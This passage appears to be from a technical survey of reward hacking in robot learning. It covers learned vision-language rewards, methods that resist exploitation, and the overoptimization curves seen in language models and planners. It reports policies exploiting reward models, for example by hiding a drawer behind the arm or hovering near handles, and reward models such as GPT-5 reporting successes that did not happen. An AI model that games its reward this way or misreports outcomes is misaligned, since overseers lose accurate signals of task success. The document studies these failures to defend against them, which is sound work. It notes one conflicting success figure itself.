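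The Stanford students tested whether a robot would exploit this. In FetchReach, a standard simulated task, an arm has to move its gripper to a red target. Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, produced a numerical reward from the camera image and a description of the task. This type of reward differs from an embedding distance, but a single camera creates the same ambiguity for both.

Before training a policy, the students measured the correlation between the reward and the gripper's closeness to the target. It was 0.6 when they moved the gripper within a plane parallel to the image and −0.2 when they moved it along the camera's axis. They then tested the trained policy on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions clustered in a narrow corridor along the camera's axis. The gripper ended within the required 0.05 units of the target in only 7% of attempts, although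 the report elsewhere gives the success rate as 0%.

The policy exploited the learned reward; it did not fail because the reward was too flat to learn from. The students report high learned rewards alongside the failures, and the clustering matches the direction that the reward could not measure. They had also already solved the task with its ordinary reward, so standard methods could solve it. The geometry resembles that of OpenAI's 2017 grasping example, in which the gripper's position misled human evaluators.

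Next, the students varied the camera angle. They call this randomization, but half of the parallel simulations used a front view and half used a side view. Success rose to 41%, and the gripper ended within 0.12 units of the target in 95% of attempts. Suppose the half-way position scores 1.0 from the front but 0.2 from the side, for an average of 0.6, while the target scores 1.0 from both. If the policy has no information about which camera is scoring it, moving to the target gives a higher average reward. Most of the failed attempts ended close to the target, which suggests that the reward was too coarse to guide the gripper over the last few centimeters.

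This was a student report on one simulated task, and training runs of about 35 hours left time for only a few experiments. The geometry doesn't depend on the task, but the 80% and 41% figures may not carry over to other robots or reward models. A second camera helps only if the failure looks different from its angle, so it would not correct a network that gives a high score to the wrong drawer from every angle.

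### Rewards designed to resist exploitation

Several methods from 2024 correct the learned reward with images from the robot's own practice. They differ mainly in how they select which of those images to give a lower reward.

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia et al., 2024) starts with a network that learns to order the frames of a demonstration, using the Bradley–Terry model to predict which of two frames comes later. Its output $p_{\mathrm{RF}}(s)$ is the estimated probability that image $s$ shows progress beyond the start. Because the network learns only from successful demonstrations, it can give high scores to states outside those demonstrations. In a two-dimensional maze with 20 demonstrations, the ranking gave high values to areas that no demonstration had visited, so an agent that moved toward higher values would not necessarily reach the goal.

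They therefore add a second network, $D(s)$, which estimates the probability that an image comes from a demonstration and not from the robot's practice. The full reward is

$$\hat r(s) = \log p_{\mathrm{RF}}(s) + \alpha \log \frac{D(s)}{1 - D(s)} ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Take $\alpha = 1$ and an unfamiliar image with a ranking score of 0.95 and $D = 0.02$. Its reward is −3.94. An image half way through the task, with a ranking score of 0.6 and $D = 0.5$, gets −0.51. The ranking alone would have favored the unfamiliar image. If the robot eventually behaves just like the demonstrations, $D$ approaches 0.5 and the correction disappears.

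On a physical arm, a robot trained with this reward learned to open a drawer after 6,079 steps of practice, while one rewarded only for resembling the demonstrations never did. The second robot's reward omitted the ranking but kept the correction, so the comparison shows the value of a detailed signal more than protection from exploitation. The maze is more direct evidence for the correction. Yang and colleagues also found that $D$ is sensitive to changes in the background, so it could penalize a robot for a harmless difference in the scene.

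Biza and colleagues mark down only failures. They take the last frames of failed attempts, $g_{\mathrm{neg}}$, and push their embeddings away from those of real successes, $g$ and $g'$. Their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VIP}} + \mathbb{E}\left[ -\omega_1 S(g, g') + \omega_2 S(g, g_{\mathrm{neg}}) \right],$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are weights. The robot that copied the arm's pose without lifting the cube would supply exactly the images that the last term needs. The VIP term then carries the lower value back to the frames that led there. The team found that training VIP further on the robot's new images was not enough without the additional terms.

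With this loss, robots learned about twice as many tasks as with the other reward-learning methods the team tried. On physical robots, learning took about one to two hours. A Boston Dynamics Spot learned several ways of opening a drawer, including by the handle and by the top edge, so the correction did not force it to copy one technique. However, the method requires identifying which attempts failed. On the physical robots, image-recognition networks and GPT-4 did this. If they misclassify a failure as a success, that failure never becomes a negative example, and the robot can continue to exploit it.

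Ayalew and colleagues need no such labels because they lower the scores of all images from the robot's practice. Their network estimates how far an image is from the start of a demonstration towards its goal, as a mean $\mu$ with a variance, and the reward is lower when the estimate is uncertain. During practice, they repeatedly train the network to output $0.9\mu$ on the robot's images, a step they call *push-back*. If each update reached its target, a failure that first scored 0.8 would score 0.28 after ten updates. They also keep training the network on the demonstrations, which stops the demonstrations' scores from falling too.

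The two kinds of training conflict once the robot succeeds, because its images then look like the demonstrations. Suppose a finished task should score 1, and the same image turns up $k$ times as often in the robot's practice as in the demonstrations. With equal variances, the two pressures balance when

$$(\mu - 1) + 0.1 k \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1 + 0.1k} .$$

The score settles at 0.91 for $k = 1$ but at 0.5 for $k = 10$. Ayalew and colleagues may have seen this effect in a simple reaching task. The robot's success peaked after 10% of training, and its return then declined, more noticeably with push-back than without. They suspect that push-back had begun to penalize good behavior.

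Push-back considerably improved performance on harder tasks such as opening a door and using a hammer. This is consistent with the original reward overrating failures, but the comparison measures the true return, not the scores the learned reward gave to failures. It therefore can't show whether the policy was exploiting the reward or receiving a misleading signal early in practice. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a variant that moves progress estimates for the robot's images toward a mean of zero with a high variance. This lowers the estimated progress and marks it as uncertain, but the method still has to distinguish a failure that looks like success from a real success.

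## How vision-language reward models give high scores to failures

A vision-language reward model's most damaging mistake is to score a failure as a success because the images resemble success, such as when the gripper is next to a handle or the arm hides an object. In tests of general-purpose models such as GPT-5, robots learned to exploit this mistake on many tasks. Models trained to evaluate robots can be harder to exploit, particularly if their training data includes real failed attempts.

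### How the models are trained and prompted

RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models all start from 4- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. They differ mainly in where their examples of failure come from.

RoboReward's 1-to-5 scores are based mostly on videos of successful demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues give a 5. A smaller collection, RoboArena, contains robots' own attempts, including failures, scored by people. To get more low-scoring examples, the team uses GPT-5 mini to describe a successful video and plan other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A smaller language model then writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a complete failure if the instruction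 is to clean the pot. The team also cuts successful videos so that they end before the robot finishes.

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer, which scores every frame, on more than a million videos, adding up three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{succ}} .$$

In a successful video of $T$ frames, the progress target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, so frame 6 of 8 gets 0.75 whatever the arm is doing. The success target is 1 for the last frame and 0 before it. Nobody knows the correct progress values for most failed attempts, so these attempts are used only in the preference loss, where the network receives a failed and a successful attempt at the same task and learns to pick the successful one. Training also uses artificial failures, made by playing part of a successful video backwards, with progress targets that fall.

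In contrast, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, took their labels entirely from the order of frames in successful or demonstration videos. They picked 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and treated later ones as closer to the goal. They then trained three separate models on these frames. The first outputs +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one, or −1 if it is further away. The second estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third judges whether the task is complete. The team froze these models and used each one to improve a policy trained by imitation. All three raised average success on simulated tasks outside their training data, and the progress model raised it most.

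A general model needs no training on robot videos to provide a reward. Schroeder and colleagues give GPT-5 the task, its own previous progress estimate, and two images from an external camera, one from the previous step and one from the current step. They ask it to describe what has changed in a few sentences and then give a percentage, which becomes the reward. Because the previous estimate is in the prompt, an overestimate at one step can influence the next. The prompt for Gemini includes a warning that the previous estimate may be wrong and an instruction to give a conservative number when in doubt, but robots still exploited Gemini's scores.

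### Learning 40 tasks from predicted progress alone

Schroeder and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own, SOLE-R1, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. At each step, it writes a short explanation of what has changed and outputs a progress value $p_t$ between −100 and 100. The reward is

$$r_t = \psi \, \mathrm{clip}(p_t, -c, c),$$

where $c$ limits the range and $\psi$ sets the scale.

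SOLE-R1's robot training data consist of 1.2 million explanations for frames from 41,000 videos. In simulation, the team interrupts successful demonstrations with random actions, so that the robot misses the handle or drops the object. The robot recovers in some of these attempts and fails in others. The simulator supplies the correct progress value, based on the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. These distances are unavailable for real videos, so the team reverses parts of successful recordings instead. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards SOLE-R1 for progress estimates close to the correct value.

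The team tested the rewards on 40 tasks in four simulated environments and on a physical arm. Each robot started with random actions, without demonstrations or access to the true reward. With SOLE-R1, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robots trained with Robometer, RoboReward and other specialized models that give no written explanation almost never succeeded, except on a few tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Starting from random actions is a hard test for these models, because their developers had mostly used them to improve policies that already succeeded sometimes.

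The team compared predicted progress with true progress and attributed most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini to exploitation, and most failures with SOLE-R1 to a weak reward signal. Robots that failed with SOLE-R1 hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle, without receiving enough reward to learn what to do next.

The comparison used the highest predicted progress in each rollout, which may overstate exploitation, because a noisy reward can produce a high maximum by chance. If a model gives a mistaken high score to 5% of frames at random, then 64% of 20-frame rollouts contain at least one. The team's manual review of 100 rollouts is therefore important additional evidence. It sorted failures by their main error:

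| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The first three errors recur across all the models. A latch may release between two scored frames, so the predicted progress stays flat although the robot has advanced. If the gripper blocks the view and makes it unclear whether the robot is holding the object, SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score. When the robot appears close to the goal, for example with its gripper beside a handle, SOLE-R1 usually predicts only moderate progress.

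GPT-5 and Gemini more often reported a complete success that had not happened. They mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp. Two errors that raise the score, giving credit for looking close and falsely reporting success, account for 60% of GPT-5's failures and 24% of SOLE-R1's.

A false success can even get more total reward than a real one if the robot reaches it sooner, because the robot is rewarded for predicted progress at every step. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps. If the robot opens a drawer in 50 steps, with its predicted progress rising evenly from 0 to 1, and then receives 1 per step, its total is 75. If it instead hides the drawer behind its arm in 10 steps, with its predicted progress rising evenly from 0 to 0.9, and then receives 0.9 per step, its total is 85.5.

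Some of SOLE-R1's advantage may come from its additional images, from the robot's wrist and from the first step, which can reveal an empty gripper that the external camera misses. However, the team found that wrist images and a longer history made GPT-5 and Gemini less useful as rewards, and these models sometimes reported several robots in the combined images. Both models are from 2025, so the counts of 7 and 5 may not hold for later ones.

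### Rewriting the instruction to remove false positives

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, developed Demo2Reward, a method that changes a model's instruction, which takes fewer resources than retraining the model. They first trained a robot without Demo2Reward on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL answered whether the robot had finished, and the answer served as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but true success stayed at zero.

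The team's tests on clips from successful demonstrations help explain this. With the original instruction, Qwen3-VL labelled 5.3% of the unfinished clips as successes, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. An unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to earn a reward, so the reward gave the robot little incentive to finish the task.

Demo2Reward typically starts from three demonstrations and cuts each one off after every frame, which produces many clips with a known answer. A second vision-language model looks at some of the mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The method keeps the new instruction $p$ if it improves

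$$\hat{\mathcal{O}}(p) = \mathrm{TNR}(p) + 0.01 \, \mathrm{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model labels correctly and TPR is the share of finished clips that it labels correctly. The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognizing every success.

In PickPlace-Can, a robot has to put a can into the right compartment. The rewritten instruction requires the can to sit stably in a compartment, with the gripper stationary and no longer holding it. This change cut false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but true positives also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model always answer "no" would score almost as much, 1.000, so the researchers run the search ten times and keep the best result.

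The zero was measured on the same clips that guided the search, all from successful demonstrations. It shows that the model no longer rewards competent attempts before they are finished, but it doesn't rule out false positives on botched attempts, such as one where the can lands beside the compartment.

The rewritten instructions still led to better policies than the original ones on both tasks in RoboMimic, another simulated benchmark, and raised success by up to 40% on four Meta-World tasks. Even policies trained with the true reward peaked at only about 60–80% success in Meta-World. On the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the rewritten instruction did almost as well as the true reward.

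When a physical arm had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about the same as with a hand-written success criterion. That criterion was also used to measure success in the experiment. It checked only whether the gripper was within a few centimeters of a target position, so it measured the lid's position only indirectly.

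Some rewritten instructions suit the network's perception better than they describe the task. One calls a blue stick red, and an alternative instruction for closing a box requires the box to be off the table. Policies trained with different versions of the box instruction were similarly successful, so a strange instruction can work. But such wording may depend on the exact scene, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

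Policies got worse when the team asked Qwen3-VL to explain its answers or showed it a successful demonstration for comparison. Explanations did help SOLE-R1, which had been trained on them. Removing them from its training made its rewards flatter and noisier, and more robots failed for lack of a clear signal.

### Why false positives hurt more than missed successes

Suppose a robot succeeds in a share $q$ of its attempts, and the reward is 1 whenever the model reports success. If FPR is the false positive rate, the expected reward is

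$$q \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-q) \cdot \mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + q\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

If the reward model were equally likely to mistake any failure for a success, the robot would still gain by succeeding more often, as long as TPR is higher than FPR. For PickPlace-Can, the gain from turning a failure into a success would be 0.739 under the original instruction and 0.688 under the new one. The new instruction should then have made learning slightly harder, but it led to a better policy.

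The likely explanation is that the mistakes were concentrated on behavior the robot could repeat. Gumbsch and colleagues report that the original instruction often produced a success signal as soon as the robot picked up the can. If every lift scored 1, a robot that never placed the can would get the full reward. With the new instruction, a lift earns nothing and a correct placement earns 0.688 on average. Missed successes make the reward less frequent, but the right behavior still earns more. But if the model misses nearly all successes, the robot has almost nothing to learn from.

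Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, had already argued that false positives are more harmful than false negatives. They trained agents in games such as Montezuma's Revenge with a reward based on the similarity between the embeddings of an agent's behavior and of an instruction. These agents often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The similarity stayed high when the researchers negated the instruction, reversed the order of two steps or left one of them out. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards through easy actions, such as moving in one direction, without carrying out the more complex actions in the instructions.

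In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the score as an estimate $h(s)$ of the best return still available from situation $s$, written $V^*(s)$. A false positive makes this estimate too high. For example, if the only reward is 1 at the goal, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the goal is 50 steps away, the best return is about 0.61. If the model wrongly marks an instruction as completed and estimates the return as if only 10 steps remained, it gives 0.90. They prove that such overestimates raise an upper bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, while missed successes do not.

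A higher bound allows a worse policy but doesn't guarantee one. The team therefore compared artificial reward models that made each type of error, and false positives lowered the agents' final scores more. The experiments used games and older embedding models, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is on robots today.

In the Robometer experiments on a physical robot, Liang and colleagues started with a pretrained policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. The team attributes RoboReward's weaker results to false positives, because it often gave the maximum score for unrelated behavior such as picking up the wrong object.

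In these experiments, the reward model's output also determined when an attempt ended. A false positive therefore reinforced the wrong behavior and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it. In the two-stage task, it could also move the robot on to the second stage too early. False positives do more harm in this setup than they would if the score were used only as a reward. Robometer's frame-by-frame scores may also explain part of its advantage, since they give the robot more guidance. Policies can still exploit Robometer. In *CriticHack*, policies fine-tuned against it opened the wrong drawer more often.

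The comparison used the smaller version of RoboReward. Lee and colleagues tested the larger version on another physical robot, where its rewards raised the success rate from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer and from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel. The rates reached 90% and 75% with rewards from a person, but only 45% and 10% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics.

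Gemini Robotics-ER made both types of error. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it identified the objects correctly but added a grasp and a pull that the video did not show. It seems to have filled in what usually happens after a gripper approaches a handle.

### Why training data should include failed attempts

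Successful videos give a reward model little reason to distinguish the robot's movements from their effects. Once the robot has grasped a drawer handle, its arm moves back as the drawer comes out. Let $a$ be how far the arm has moved back and $d$ how far the drawer is open, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In a successful video, $a = d$ in every frame after the grasp, so the estimate

$$\hat p = w a + (1-w) d$$

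fits perfectly for any weight $w$. Now suppose the gripper slips off the handle and the arm moves back alone. With $a = 1$ and $d = 0$, the estimate is $w$. A model that learned $w = 0.8$ gives this failure 80% progress, although the drawer hasn't moved. If the training data include this failure with a target of 0, only $w = 0$ fits.

In a real failure, the arm can complete its movement without the intended effect. Cutting or reversing a video of a robot successfully moving a drawer doesn't reproduce this, because the arm and the drawer still move together in every frame. Pairing the video with a different instruction teaches the model to check which task the robot performed, but the video still shows a competent execution.

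The SOLE-R1 experiments support this explanation. When Schroeder and colleagues removed the attempts with random actions from the training data but kept the reversed videos, exploitation increased substantially. Robots learned to hover near objects, copy the poses of successful attempts or hide their failures from the camera. Removing the general training data on spatial relations and changes between images also increased exploitation, so failed attempts are not the only training data that protects against it.

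Liang and colleagues measured how adding failures to Robometer's training data changes the reward model itself. They tested three versions on newly recorded videos, outside the training data, of five types of robot and of human hands. Three of these six were new to the model. The version trained only on progress in successful videos tracked the passage of time in successful attempts very well, with a correlation of 0.93, but was poor at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts, with a Kendall's τ of 0.31 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance). Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised τ to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.24 and then to 0.32. The correlation on successful videos hardly changed, so testing on successes alone would have missed the improvement.

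Most of this gain came from the comparisons without real failures, which suggests that artificial failures are useful too. Lee and colleagues found the same with the smaller RoboReward model. Its average error on the 1-to-5 scale rose from 0.845 to 1.450 when the training data left out the altered instructions and shortened videos. On RoboArena alone, the error was about 0.80 either way. The real failures in RoboArena all come from one type of robot, so they did not prepare the model for other types.

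Wu and colleagues showed that a reward model trained without failed attempts can still improve a policy. Their policies had already learned the tasks by imitation, which may have kept them closer to the situations in the successful videos. A robot that starts from random actions encounters many more kinds of failure. Even SOLE-R1's training covers only some of them, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit its errors in unfamiliar situations.

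## How true performance changes as a policy is optimized harder

Optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward often helps at first, while high scores mostly go to good behavior. Further optimization can lower the true reward, because a growing share of the gain in score comes from errors in the imperfect one. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in language models, where scoring thousands of answers takes few resources. In robot experiments from 2026, the true return rose and then fell on some tasks, but on others it fell from the start or kept rising.

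### The curve in language models

People can't judge tens of thousands of answers for every experiment, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each smaller model and recorded the scores from both the smaller model and the gold model.

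They measured the amount of optimization as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N} .$$

It is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method, with separate constants $a$ and $b$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

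If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-N, the true reward peaks at $d = 2$, or about 147 samples, and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$, or about 24 million samples. The team proposed the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because the team chose the formulas by trying several against the data.

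Random errors alone would not make the true reward peak. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the true reward keeps rising at half the rate of the learned one. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as scores rise, for example because the optimized answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of the $b$ term, which shrank steadily as the reward models got larger. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

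Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the distance $d$ is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing the two methods.

Later studies found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on math word problems again rose and then fell as N increased in best-of-N sampling.

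### Why the true return stops rising

Many training methods maximize the learned reward $\hat r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a complete behavior, such as a rollout, and a smaller $\beta$ means harder optimization. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the exact solution. Define a new policy that multiplies the probability of each behavior by $e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$, with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

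$$\pi_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\hat r(x)/\beta} .$$

Solving this equation for the reward gives $\hat r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. This solution is called the *exponential tilt* of the reference policy. Training a network only approximates it, because the network can't adjust the probability of each behavior separately. But the MPPI planner's weights, which are proportional to $e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$, are exactly this tilt applied to the sampled plans, with the temperature $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

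Take the reference policy that opens the middle drawer in 20% of rollouts, the top drawer in 10% and no drawer in 70%. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for the middle drawer, 2 for the top one and 0 for neither, while the true reward is 1 for the middle drawer and 0 otherwise. The tilted policy then behaves as follows:

| $\beta$ | Middle drawer | Top drawer | No drawer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No optimization | 20% | 10% | 70% |
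| 2 | 25% | 21% | 54% |
| 1.03 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 71% | 9% |

Success peaks at 27% and then falls toward zero. To see why, let $\eta = 1/\beta$, so that a higher $\eta$ means harder optimization. Each behavior's probability changes at the rate $\pi_\beta(x)\,(\hat r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r])$, so a behavior becomes more common only while it scores above the current average. Multiplying by the true reward $R(x)$ and adding up over all behaviors gives

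$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(R, \hat r).$$

The true return therefore rises exactly while the learned and true rewards are positively correlated under the tilted policy. In the example, opening the middle drawer always scores 1, but the average score starts at 0.4 and climbs as the top drawer becomes more common. When the average reaches 1, the correlation is zero, and after that the middle drawer scores below average.

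Bakshi and Bose use this rule to analyze planners, and also show that for small distances the gain is approximately

$$\Delta R \approx \sqrt{2}\, \rho\, \sigma_R\, d ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the true reward. A positive correlation of the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues require thus promises only that the first small step will help.

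Before success peaks in the example, it rises by 7 percentage points, while wrong-drawer failures rise by 26. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual test for overoptimization, a fall in the true reward, misses a failure that grows while success is still rising.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four shapes the curve can take: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The paper also states a theorem that best-of-N and similar methods produce at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this claim is too strong. Suppose candidates succeed if their score is below the 50th percentile or between the 99th and 99.99th, and fail otherwise. Best-of-N then succeeds 51% of the time with one sample, 8% with five, 92% with 300 and almost never with 100,000.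 The theorem does hold for best-of-N if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that assumption, a builder who finds a peak can't be sure it is the only one.

### A planner that searches harder

In September 2026, Wan and colleagues wrote that little work had been done on how far a robot policy can be optimized before its score stops tracking the task. Two months later, Bakshi and Bose published measurements for sampling-based planning. Their MPPI planner searches among random variations on the plan of a *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behavior. The sampled plans serve as the reference. At a temperature of $\lambda = 3$, the search only weakly favors high-scoring plans, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ it nearly always picks the highest-scoring one.

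The planner tested every plan in an exact copy of the simulator, so it never mispredicted where a plan would lead. The team also ran the planner with the true reward to measure how much return a search can gain or lose when the reward has no errors. In another control, the planner gave all plans equal weight, so it did no searching, but it still lost some return because random variations disturbed the cloned policy's actions.

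Two of the tasks use simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers. In the others, a simulated arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program that imitated a fallible judge labelled most of the arm comparisons, and the two researchers labelled some. The learned rewards in the main experiments used the simulator's state rather than camera images, so the results are evidence more about optimization than about vision. A smaller test with images gave a similar result.

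The table gives the true return, with the number of successful runs in parentheses.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
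| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

The worst result came with a reward learned from human labels, where hard search cut the return on the drawer task by 76%, from 898 to 216. The robot opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, although the cloned policy had opened it in all 10 of its runs. Gentle search did little harm, but at temperatures of 0.1 and below the drawer always stayed shut. Using 500 human labels didn't help. On the tasks where hard search made performance worse, the learned rewards still agreed with 75–97% of held-out labels.

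In the control with the true reward, hard search still did worse than the cloned policy on Hopper, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell over later. The learned reward is therefore responsible for only part of the loss on Hopper. On the drawer task, the true reward raised the return to 1,090, so the search itself was not the problem.

The damage also occurred without an exact simulator. When the planner used a learned model of the robot's motion, planning with the true reward still beat the cloned policy on HalfCheetah and the drawer. With the learned reward, searching hard instead of gently again lowered the return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer.

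### Three shapes and two kinds of failure

Bakshi and Bose plotted the change in true return against $d$, the square root of the divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Within each task, the points lay close to a curve of the same form as the best-of-N formula for language models:

$$\Delta J = a\,d - b\,d^2 .$$

The curve explained 79–99% of the variation. The return peaked at a distance of about 1.2 for HalfCheetah and 1.0 for Hopper. A planner that divided its weight equally among the best 61 of 256 plans would reach a distance of 1.2, so even a mild search could reach the peak. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, $a$ was negative and the return fell from the start. On the window task, the return rose throughout.

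The researchers fitted these curves after seeing the results, with two free constants per task, so the curves mainly summarize the data. A better test of the theory is whether the correlation $\rho$ predicts the initial slope. In 11 of 13 settings, the prediction was within 6% of the measured slope.

The learned reward's scores for the episodes the robot carried out suggest two kinds of failure. One is ordinary exploitation of unfamiliar states. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the score rose sharply as the true return fell. In one recorded run, the robot lifted its hand into a corner that the labelled data didn't cover, where the learned reward was high.

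On the plate task, and on the drawer task with human labels, the score of the executed episode fell along with the true return. The planner chose plans with high predicted scores, but the robot never achieved those scores. Chance errors can produce this pattern. If 256 plans are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest score is too high by about 2.8 standard deviations on average. The robot executes only the first action of the highest-scoring plan, then plans again with new errors and chooses another overrated plan. In a recorded drawer run with human labels, the arm made the pulling motion about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it.

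The second pattern is a borderline case of exploitation, because optimization raised the scores of the plans but not of the behavior that followed. The researchers based both explanations on their interpretation of the scores and did not test the mechanisms directly.

More labels sometimes solved the problem. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search on the drawer task reached a return of 948, higher than the cloned policy's. The initial slope turned positive at about 1,200 labels. But on the plate task, the return was still only 319 with 2,000 labels.

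On the window task, search raised the return at every label budget, from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Random variation in the plans lowered the true plan return by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.7–2.2 on the other tasks. Selecting plans by the learned reward raised it by 0.7–1.0 standard deviations, which more than offset the loss. So an imperfect reward can be safe to optimize hard when it ranks the available plans well and varying the plans does little harm.

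### Choosing among candidate actions

The same team also tested best-of-N, using the learned reward to choose among N noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. When the reward was trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, choosing among 16 or more candidates performed much worse than taking a single noisy action on both the drawer and plate tasks. With 2,000 comparisons, it performed better than a single noisy action at every N.

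Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this method on a larger policy, π0.5. This vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They used 60 simulated cases in which the robot had to complete a task while obeying constraints such as avoiding a person's hand. The model sampled N short action sequences at a time, with N up to 75, and a *verifier* scored them and chose one. The researchers ran each case ten times at each value of N.

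The verifier was a copy of the simulator with deliberate errors. One version added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. The errors affected only the scores, so the team could rescore each chosen action in the accurate simulator.

| Setting | N | Safe completion | Constraint violations |
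|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 60 cases, accurate verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
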